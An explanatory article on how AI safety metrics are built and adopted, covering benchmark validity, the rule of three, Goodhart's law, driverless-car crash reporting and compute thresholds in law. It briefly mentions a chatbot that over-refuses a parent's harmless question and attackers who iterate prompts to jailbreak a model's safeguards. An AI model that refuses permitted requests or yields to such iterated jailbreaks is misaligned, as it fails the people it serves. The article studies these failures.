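# How quantitative safety metrics for AI are adopted by developers and regulators

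## What a safety metric is and what it takes to adopt one

A safety metric is a number, produced by a stated procedure, that people use as evidence of how safe or dangerous an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. AI companies publish safety metrics when they release a system, and some have promised to hold a system back if a metric crosses a set threshold. Governments have begun to write metrics into law. Those in use include crashes per million miles, the amount of computation used to train a model, scores on standard tests, and estimated probabilities of catastrophe.

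Suppose a chatbot's developer wants to know how often it gives harmful answers, such as instructions for making a poison. The developer writes a set of dangerous requests, sends them to the chatbot, and has a person or another AI model judge each answer. The share of answers judged harmful is the metric. If the developer decides beforehand to release the chatbot only if that share is below 1%, then 1% is a threshold, which is a value fixed in advance that triggers a decision or a duty. Thresholds can be set for what a model can do (capability thresholds) or for the estimated probability and severity of harm (risk thresholds). *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, suggests that even competing companies may find it in their own interest to share carefully defined thresholds.

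### Outcomes, proxies and validity

The chatbot's rate of harmful answers is a proxy measure. It is based on the text of the answers, which is easy to observe, on the assumption that more harmful answers mean more harm. An outcome measure would count the harm itself, in this case the people poisoned. The proxy can overstate harm, because a reader may do nothing with a dangerous answer, or understate it, because an answer that looks mild to a judge may still hurt someone in a fragile state.

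Developers rely heavily on proxies because real harms are often rare or happen where developers can't see them. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items with a scoring rule. They found that 79% score a system mainly or only by the proportion of answers that pass or fail. Under this kind of scoring, an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent can count the same, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harms. Yu and colleagues also object to treating the refusal rate, the share of dangerous requests that a system declines, as a real-world result. Nobody has established how most of these scores relate to actual harm, so halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users.

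More metrics apply to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes how often an agent breaks policy, how severe the consequences are, and how often a human supervisor has to step in. These aren't simple to interpret either, because a low intervention rate can mean that the agent is safe or that the supervisor has stopped paying attention.

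Validity is the degree to which a metric measures what its users say it measures. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports that attempts to jailbreak Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (to get past its safeguards through prompting) succeeded 40% of the time by a conventional score, but never by a score that counted only answers with the potential to do real harm. The results differed partly because the conventional kind of score can count a refusal as a breach. The paper acknowledges that the second score also has a weakness, because there is no agreed definition of "actionable harm".

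A metric also needs to be reliable, meaning that repeating the measurement gives about the same result. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) asks for stability across evaluators and across random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that make a model's answers vary from run to run. According to Yu and colleagues, safety scores frequently shift with the phrasing of a prompt or the version of the AI model used as a judge. Even a reliable metric may not be valid. For example, a judge that mistakes every polite refusal for compliance will produce the same wrong rate each time.

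### The denominator problem

Suppose the developer now looks outside the laboratory and collects reports of people whom the chatbot has hurt. There were 50 last year and 100 this year. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that a doubled count has at least four possible explanations. The chatbot may be failing more often, or people may have become more willing to report failures or better at detecting them. It may also be that twice as many people are using the chatbot, each at the same risk as before. Telling these explanations apart requires at least a denominator, which is the number of opportunities for harm. Dividing the count by the denominator gives a rate.

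Santoro argues that driverless cars are the exception because regulators can observe both crashes and miles driven. Elsewhere, there is usually no count of how often AI is used to serve as the denominator. For instance, nearly every Fortune 500 company uses software to track job applicants, but nobody counts the individual hiring decisions that AI influences.

Even where the data could exist, someone has to choose the denominator for a rate of harm. Santoro gives three candidates for AI in hospitals: every output a model generates, including the hundreds that may run unseen during a single stay; every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation; and, the coarsest measure, every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. If a hospital had 10 harmed patients, 100,000 outputs, 5,000 assisted decisions and 1,000 encounters, its rate of harm would be 0.01%, 0.2% or 1%,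 respectively. A vendor and a patients' group would probably choose different denominators. None of these rates would show that the AI caused the harm, which Santoro notes would require comparing assisted care with unassisted care.

Laboratory tests measure failures against a known number of test prompts, but the resulting rate is a poor guide to harm in use because the testers decide how many prompts of each type to include. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of dangerous requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations in which such requests occur. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalence figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The model refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and those involving hate or toxicity (95.1%), but the hateful kind were nearly three times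 as common in real use. The estimated exposure was about 1 query in 100,000 for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate, roughly a sixfold difference. The estimate is rough because it assumes that real users phrase their requests much as the testers did.

### What a clean test result supports

Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 300 dangerous requests and gets no harmful answers. The observed rate of harmful answers is zero, but the true rate, *p*, may be higher. Each test has a 1 − *p* chance of producing no harmful answer, so *n* independent tests have a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of producing none. By convention, the developer rules out values of *p* that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 tests. The strongest claim the developer can make with 95% confidence is that the true rate is below 1%.

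Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from medicine, where a 1995 paper addressed mainly to surgeons, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, warned against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has yet gone wrong. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators have adopted the rule in their official guidance, which applies it to side effects that never appeared in a trial. The same guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that doctors and patients happen to send in, which is another example of the denominator problem.

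A chatbot that gives a harmful answer once in 200 requests still has about a 22% chance of passing 300 tests without a fault. If a popular chatbot received a million dangerous requests a day, a true rate just under 1% would mean almost 10,000 harmful answers daily. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 tests without a harmful answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight public test suites and found that the largest had 2,100 prompts. On one suite of 313 prompts, a model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a perfect score 73% of the time.

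This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent of one another and that they resemble a random draw from real use. Developers' published results often violate the first assumption. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reported results at or near zero and found that an OpenAI figure came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic figure was a count of tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. A hundred attempts at one task provide information mostly about that task, so they cannot be counted as a hundred independent tests. If a developer reports "0%" without a denominator, readers cannot apply the rule at all.

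The second assumption fails when someone sets out to misuse the system, because an attacker does not draw requests at random. He tries a phrasing, adjusts it based on the answer, and keeps whatever works. Suppose that one phrasing in 100,000 gets past the chatbot's safeguards. Three hundred random tests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online. The rate from random testing is correct for random requests, but it doesn't measure how often an attacker would succeed. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that evaluators report results under attack separately from ordinary results and never average the two.

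*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes a rule for when to stop testing. After each test, the developer updates an upper bound on the probability that the next input will produce a kind of failure not yet seen, and stops once the bound falls below a chosen threshold. This limits the risk of stopping too early. In its basic form, the method assumes that inputs arrive independently from one fixed distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs that violate this assumption.

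### Levels of uptake

A metric's soundness does not determine how much influence it has. We can separate four levels of uptake. At the first level, someone *reports* the metric, as when a developer publishes a chatbot's rate of harmful answers in a document that accompanies the release. At the second, people *use it in decisions*, as when the developer delays a release because the rate is above 1%. At the third, a law or technical standard *names* it. At the fourth, it is *binding with a penalty*, so a developer who misses the threshold or fails to measure faces a fine or loses permission to operate.

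Time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete, are mostly just reported, while AI companies use capability thresholds to guide release decisions. Adoption of training compute has gone further, since the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount. Driverless-car companies must report crashes to US regulators, and crash rates come closer to measuring harm than the other metrics do.

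### Why institutions turn to numbers

A metric may rise through these levels because people distrust experts, rather than because the evidence for it has improved. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996), a shorter restatement of the historian Theodore Porter's 1995 book, argues that the insistence on impersonal rules is a response to distrust. Experts with powerful critics can't rely on their own judgement as trusted experts can, so they need a procedure that seems to leave it out.

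His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. Its engineers had long chosen projects through professional opinion and political bargaining, and the members of Congress who oversaw them wanted projects for their own districts and did not check the calculations closely. In 1936 a flood control act required the Corps to find that a project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could be authorised. Spending grew, and so did opposition. Electricity companies and railroads, which disliked competition from public dams and canals, sent representatives to the hearings to question the Corps about its sampling, traffic forecasts and interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but they forced the engineers to explain their methods in detail.

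The Corps had more serious trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams. Both wanted a project on the Kings River in California, and their different methods of calculating benefits gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came to look like the only way to avoid another such fight, and the agencies gave up some of their independence to get them. Twenty-five years after publishing *Trust in Numbers*, Porter stressed that the engineers had adopted the calculations reluctantly. Once they had claimed that it was all arithmetic, opponents could hold them to that claim.

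If Porter is right, the demand for AI safety metrics should be strongest where regulators and the public doubt a developer's word, and rival methods should create pressure for a common one. His account explains much less about which metric gets adopted, and it doesn't require that metric to be valid. For example, in the 1920s and 1930s, leaders of the American accounting profession argued that standard figures mislead without expert interpretation. Porter thinks they had a point, but they largely lost the argument because regulators feared that investors would lose confidence in accounts that depended on discretion.

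### What pressure does to a measure

Porter also describes what tends to follow when tax authorities write detailed rules because they cannot trust people to pay a fair share. Accountants find loopholes, and the authorities write more rules. Economists know a general version of this problem as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975 while writing about British monetary policy. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of that paper, recounts the trouble the authorities had running a system they adopted in 1971. His law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the regularity may be genuine but depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form,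 that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies this version to AI benchmarks.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens, and the chatbot can illustrate each.

- *Regressional.* A score is the true quality plus some noise. A developer who tests twenty versions of the chatbot and releases the best scorer has selected partly for luck, so the winner's true safety is likely to be worse than its score. No choice of metric avoids this unless the metric is exact.
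- *Extremal.* Refusing more dangerous requests may go with greater safety over the ordinary range. Pushed to the limit, it yields a chatbot that also refuses a worried parent who asks which household chemicals are poisonous.
- *Causal.* The developer adds a filter for words that happen to appear in the test prompts. The score improves, and users who choose other words get the same answers as before.
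- *Adversarial.* A developer that mainly wants to launch on time trains the chatbot on the test questions, or publishes only the tests it passed.

The last of these matters most once a metric reaches the law, because the party being measured then has its own reasons to want a good score. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines Goodhart's law as a compliance problem in which companies optimise for the metric instead of the outcome behind it. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics in the 1970s. In the version Manheim and Garrabrant quote, relying more on an indicator in decisions increases the pressure to corrupt it and makes it more likely to distort the process it was meant to monitor. A school experiment in Texarkana, in the southern United States, showed both effects. The schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and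 the contractors taught the answers to particular test items, so the scores no longer showed what pupils had learned and the children got worse teaching.

Song and colleagues recommend keeping test materials secure so that developers cannot game them. That would reduce the adversarial problem, but outsiders would have to trust whoever holds the secret test. In Porter's history, by contrast, the railroads could challenge the Corps because the Corps had to explain its calculations in public.

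## Driverless cars: from disengagements to crash rates

Measuring safety by outcomes is more practical for driverless cars than for any other kind of AI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes the number of injury crashes its cars have per million miles. But for years the industry's best-known safety metric was a proxy called the disengagement, which California made companies report from 2014 and abandoned in 2026.

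### What California counted

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends and a person takes over, either because the system has a fault or because the person decides to step in. Companies usually test their cars with a safety driver behind the wheel who can take over. California required every company with a testing permit to report each year how far its cars had driven themselves on public roads and how often they had disengaged. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), an announcement by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the year to November 2025.

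Companies did not have to report disengagements in simulations, on private roads or during tests in other states. They also did not have to report disengagements on trips made under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. As Waymo's taxi business grew, the reports therefore covered a shrinking share of its driving.

Disengagements had reached the third level of uptake because the law named the metric. But the state set no threshold for it, so companies only had to disclose their numbers.

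### Why the number misled

A safety driver may take over because the car is drifting towards a parked lorry, because they are nervous near a school, or because they have reached the end of the planned route. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules that replaced disengagement reports, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of automated driving, including routine and precautionary ones. The department's February announcement describes disengagements more narrowly, as takeovers prompted by a technical failure or other concern. A company that followed the narrower description would have reported fewer events than one that followed the broader description, even if their cars drove identically.

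Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars drive. Suppose one company drives 100,000 miles on wide suburban streets and has 10 disengagements, while another drives the same distance in central San Francisco and has 100. The second company's rate is ten times as high, even though its system may be better.

A company could improve its reported disengagement rate without improving its cars. It could test on easy roads, or try out unfinished software in Arizona and bring only the mature version to California. It could also tell its safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would make the tests more dangerous because safety drivers are there to take over as a precaution.

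Journalists ranked companies by their disengagement figures, usually as miles per disengagement, although the California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies. The rankings were easy to produce because every company testing in the state had to report its mileage and disengagements each year. There were few alternatives, since federal crash reporting began only in 2021 and most companies still don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

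Ranking companies by miles per event also distorts the differences between them. Waymo makes this point about crashes, citing a checklist of good practice for such studies, and the same arithmetic applies to disengagements. An improvement from 1,000 to 2,000 miles per disengagement means 50 fewer disengagements in 100,000 miles, while an improvement from 10,000 to 20,000 means only five fewer, although it looks much larger in a table.

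### The rules of April 2026

The DMV published draft rules in April 2025 and received 80 written comments in the first round. The industry collectively opposed an expansion of disengagement reporting. Companies argued that disengagements had a weaker connection with safety than two other events, system failures and immobilised vehicles, because so many disengagements were discretionary. The department accepted the argument and removed the requirement. It adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls them the most comprehensive in the country. Companies must now report several things in place of disengagements:

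- *System failures.* A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. The company reports the time, the place and the cause, in language that a non-technical reader can follow.
- *Immobilisations.* A car with no human driver stops driving itself. The company reports where this happened, the speed limit there and any manual intervention.
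- *Hard braking.* A car slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.
- *Miles travelled.* Companies that are testing report their mileage every month, separately for cars with and without a safety driver.

Companies must also send California their federal crash reports. If the federal government withdraws its reporting order, the state will keep applying the June 2025 version. Police can issue notices for traffic violations by driverless cars, and the manufacturer must pass these notices on to the DMV.

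Industry objections also shaped the details. The department narrowed the braking rule to faster roads because it feared that companies would otherwise report many harmless manoeuvres. The public might misread these as signs of danger, even though a good driver brakes hard when a child runs into the road. The department also dropped a demand that companies explain the causes of each braking event, after they complained that reviewing the events by hand took too much work.

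The new definition of a system failure removes most of the noise from routine takeovers, but companies must now judge whether a malfunction occurred. For example, a safety driver might grab the wheel because the car misjudged a cyclist's path. If every component worked as designed, the company might conclude that there was no malfunction and report nothing, even though the driver may have prevented an injury. The DMV can ask for more information only about incidents it knows of.

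The mileage requirement may prove the most useful change. It gives the state the miles driven by every company testing there, which it needs to calculate crash rates. The department also planned to extend the requirement to commercial service.

### Crashes against a human benchmark

A driverless car's crash rate is usually judged against that of human drivers in the same places. Waymo's comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

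Waymo counts its own cars' crashes using the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside its car. It leaves out incidents in which nothing touched its vehicle or the vehicle was properly parked, because police databases don't count human-driven cars in those situations either.

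The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, excludes freeways, and then makes two adjustments.

The human benchmark needs to be adjusted for location because crash rates vary within a city and a taxi service drives most where demand is highest. Waymo weights the human crash rate in each small area by the share of its own miles driven there. If Waymo drove 80% of its miles in a district with 5 human crashes per million miles and 20% in a district with 1, the benchmark would be 4.2.

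The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that people do not report 32% of injury crashes to police, so Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers to compensate. It does not adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
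| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 1,023. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals for its rates with an exact Poisson method, a standard technique for counts of independent events. For 182 crashes, this method gives a range of about 156 to 210, or a reduction of 79% to 85%. There were about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. The range for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be from 85% to 99%.

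These confidence intervals account for chance in Waymo's own counts but not for errors in the human benchmark. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, for example, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo acknowledges that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on the correction, and that the national estimate behind it may not fit the cities where Waymo operates.

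A simpler mistake is to compare Waymo's rate, which counts vehicles in crashes, with a human rate that counts crashes. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so using the lower figure would nearly double the driverless fleet's apparent risk relative to human drivers.

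### Reporting differences and the federal order

Since 2021, a federal Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. NHTSA wanted the reports mainly to find defects, and at first it required them for every incident with physical contact. Human drivers typically have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injuries or more than about $1,000 in damage, and they often don't report even those. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers.

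Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that federal records list 797 crashes involving Waymo vehicles in six months. That count cannot be compared with police statistics because it includes so many minor contacts and has no denominator, such as miles driven.

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) dealt with the reporting problem by lowering the driverless crash figure, whereas Waymo raised the human figure to include unreported crashes. The three work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. They took the federal records for July 2021 to December 2024, merged 1,692 reports into 977 distinct incidents, and removed those that were not real crashes, did not happen on a public road, or happened under manual control. That left 736 with a usable description.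 They read each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. Their answer was yes or maybe for 22%.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent (interval: 68% to 89%).

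This result and Waymo's 82% are better evidence together than either is alone, because they agree even though the underlying rates are so different. Teoh and colleagues put human injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark. They did not correct for unreported crashes or weight the figures towards busy districts. But their method also produced a lower injury crash rate for Waymo, 0.28 per million miles, so the ratio was nearly the same.

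The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the weaker San Francisco result may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but it was based on only two crashes.

Reading crash descriptions is also slow and subjective, and many contain redactions. Teoh and colleagues consider the method unsustainable as fleets grow, and ask NHTSA to keep one clean record per crash and require every company to report its mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls current federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

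### Who produces the figures

Waymo's employees wrote most of the studies behind its figures, and the company has an interest in the result. Waymo responds that journals have peer-reviewed the methods and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. The company is also legally required to report crashes, and NHTSA can investigate a company whose reports look inconsistent.

The IIHS study partly settles the matter, since the researchers chose their own method and sorted the crashes themselves. They still had to take the mileage from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. No federal rule requires companies to disclose their mileage, and the others release little or nothing. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 50 crashes that Teoh and colleagues judged possibly reportable, but they couldn't calculate its crash rate without mileage. The favourable evidence therefore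 applies to Waymo and not to driverless cars in general. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report. This method needs no mileage, but it cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

Waymo also decided in June 2025 to focus its website on the most severe outcomes, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). There is a good case for this, because injuries matter more than dents and the records for severe crashes are more complete. The figures for minor crashes are still available as downloads, where fewer people will see them.

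According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can work as public relations by playing down unusual failures, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. For example, a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes does not affect an injury rate unless someone is hurt in a resulting crash. California's count of immobilised vehicles should capture some of these events.

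### Which human driver?

The average human driver is also a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures only how its cars change the number of crashes on today's roads. It says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

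Critics quoted by Infobae add that Waymo's cars are new and have automatic emergency braking, while the cars people drive include old ones without it. Insurance data suggest that this explains little of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, carried out with Waymo, of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo's bodily injury claims were 92% less frequent than those of human drivers overall, and 90% less frequent than those of people driving recent models.

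A more serious complication is that driverless cars can be empty, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an unoccupied vehicle. Empty cars lower the injury rate even if the driving is no safer. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag show about the same reduction as crashes that injure someone, so empty cars probably account for only a small part of the result.

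### Deaths and the 275 million miles

Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. In a 2016 report, *Driving to Safety*, the American policy research institute RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that their death rate was no worse than that of human drivers. RAND took the human rate from 2013, when 32,719 people died in crashes in the United States over nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 per 100 million miles.

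The rule of three gives the answer, with miles in place of tests. At the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, the distance needed for 95% confidence is

*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need twelve and a half years to cover the distance.

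The figure of 275 million miles assumes the most favourable case, in which the cars have no deaths. With one death, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Cars with a fifth of the human death rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles, and so of failing the test. If the cars were only 20% safer than people, proving that they were safer would take about 5 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 54 deaths and the cars in about 44, a difference just large enough to rule out chance.

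Waymo's 271 million miles nearly match RAND's minimum of 275 million, but differences in roads and software make the comparison less direct. RAND's rate covers every kind of American road, while the miles in Waymo's analysis exclude freeways and come mostly from a few cities with little snow. Waymo's total also combines all versions of its software. A company that updates its cars every few weeks never drives that far with the same system, so the calculation holds only if new versions are at least as safe as old ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Koopman calls RAND's paper dated and says later work has exposed many limits to such calculations. Another participant defends the paper as a correct answer to a deliberately simple question.

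Waymo relies on indirect evidence about deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the reconstructions only cover crashes that human drivers have already had, so they won't reveal new kinds of failure peculiar to machines.

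RAND's result is most problematic for a regulator deciding whether to let a company start commercial service. Only a large commercial fleet can cover hundreds of millions of miles, so the regulator has to decide before there is proof of safety. For ordinary cars, California requires 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before commercial service. If a company completed one stage's 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the rule of three would show only that its injury crash rate was below 60 per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark. Regulators can use the mileage requirement to identify a very unsafe system, but not to establish that a system is as safe as a human driver.

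### The safety case as an alternative

Traditional vehicle standards avoid this statistical problem by testing equipment, such as brakes and seat belts, against a fixed requirement. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that an automated car could meet every US federal standard and still drive into a wall, because none of those standards covers how the car drives. Fraade-Blanar later helped write the study on which Waymo's human benchmarks are based.

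Regulators have increasingly turned to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A company might claim that its driverless taxi can handle pedestrians at night on city streets. It would list the ways the taxi could fail, explain what prevents each failure, and support this with simulations, track tests and road data. The argument can include crash rates and other metrics, but no single metric determines the outcome.

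California now requires companies applying for a driverless testing permit to describe their safety case. The description must cover component reliability, the safety of the intended driving behaviour, AI safety, cybersecurity and daily operations. During the consultation, some members of the public proposed instead that any company with more than three accidents face a public hearing and possible suspension. The DMV rejected this, saying that a rigid count was the wrong way to evaluate a whole system. The limit also didn't account for how much each company drove, so a company with thousands of taxis would have reached it long before a company with ten, even if its cars drove more safely.

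The United Nations took the same approach in the rules that its vehicle standards forum adopted on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes them as the first global regulations for fully automated driving. There are two parallel texts because countries regulate vehicles differently. In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said that both texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

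*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, describes what the draft for countries with either system requires of manufacturers. A manufacturer must run a safety management system that covers a vehicle's whole life, with regular internal and external audits. It must define the conditions in which the car may drive itself, such as road types, speeds and weather, and make the case that the car poses no unreasonable risk in those conditions. After launch, it must monitor its cars, investigate dangerous events, report them to the authorities and revise its hazard analysis. The draft also includes requirements for driving behaviour, such as not causing a collision, but gives no numbers for them.

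A single pass mark would have been hard to set. A crash rate that is excellent for a taxi in central San Francisco would be poor for a lorry on an empty motorway, and no manufacturer could demonstrate a death rate before launch. A fixed set of test scenarios would be practical, but manufacturers could tune their software to pass it, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The flexible approach also let governments with very different legal systems agree on one framework. But this approach fits American law badly, because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective. Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

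The rules set a general level of performance, that of a competent and careful human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, so an 82% reduction in injury crashes against that benchmark does not directly show that a car meets it. The UN texts give no crash rate for a competent and careful driver, so the manufacturer has to argue in its safety case that the car meets the standard, using simulations, track tests and trials on real roads. The authority then judges whether the evidence is credible, and can demand audits, demonstrations or further tests. In March 2026, delegates were still working on a document to guide these judgements. Until authorities develop some shared practice, they could reach different verdicts on the same car.

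One way to make the standard concrete is to compare how drivers handle particular situations, which requires no mileage data. Waymo already does this with a model of an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict develop. An engineer can simulate a car pulling out of a side road, give the modelled human and the automated system the same view, and see which avoids the crash. But the result depends on how quickly the modelled human reacts and how hard they brake, so a manufacturer could make the test easier by modelling a human with slow reactions.

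The safety case moves the difficult judgements from a public number to a long technical document that few people will read. California asks only for a description of the evidence, because the full material may be too large and too technical to submit. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review a case, but those experts must keep commercial information confidential. A crash rate is cruder, but outsiders can check it, as the IIHS did. Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, then uses the crash rates that follow to check whether that process worked.

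## Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers chose training compute as the trigger for legal duties on the most powerful general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers wanted the duties to apply before a model's release, when there is no harm to count. Even after release, nobody has a count of harm from these models comparable to the count of a driverless car's crashes.

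Training compute is a proxy for risk, not a direct measure of safety. Using it this way assumes that more compute makes a model better at predicting text, that better prediction makes it more capable, and that a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it misbehaves. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the fullest case for using the metric in law, but call it a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

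The evidence is strongest for the first assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, cites data on 231 language models in which larger training runs clearly went with better text prediction. But compute is only weakly related to average scores across many tasks, and it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. This matters because lawmakers worry about specific abilities, such as hacking, not average scores.

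### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A presumption of "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | Enacted in 2025 |
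| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar duties | Enacted in 2025 |

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, can perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would take about a year to reach the EU threshold and ten years to reach the US threshold.

Crossing the EU threshold is lawful, but it creates a legal presumption that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, so training compute has reached the fourth level of uptake, binding with a penalty.

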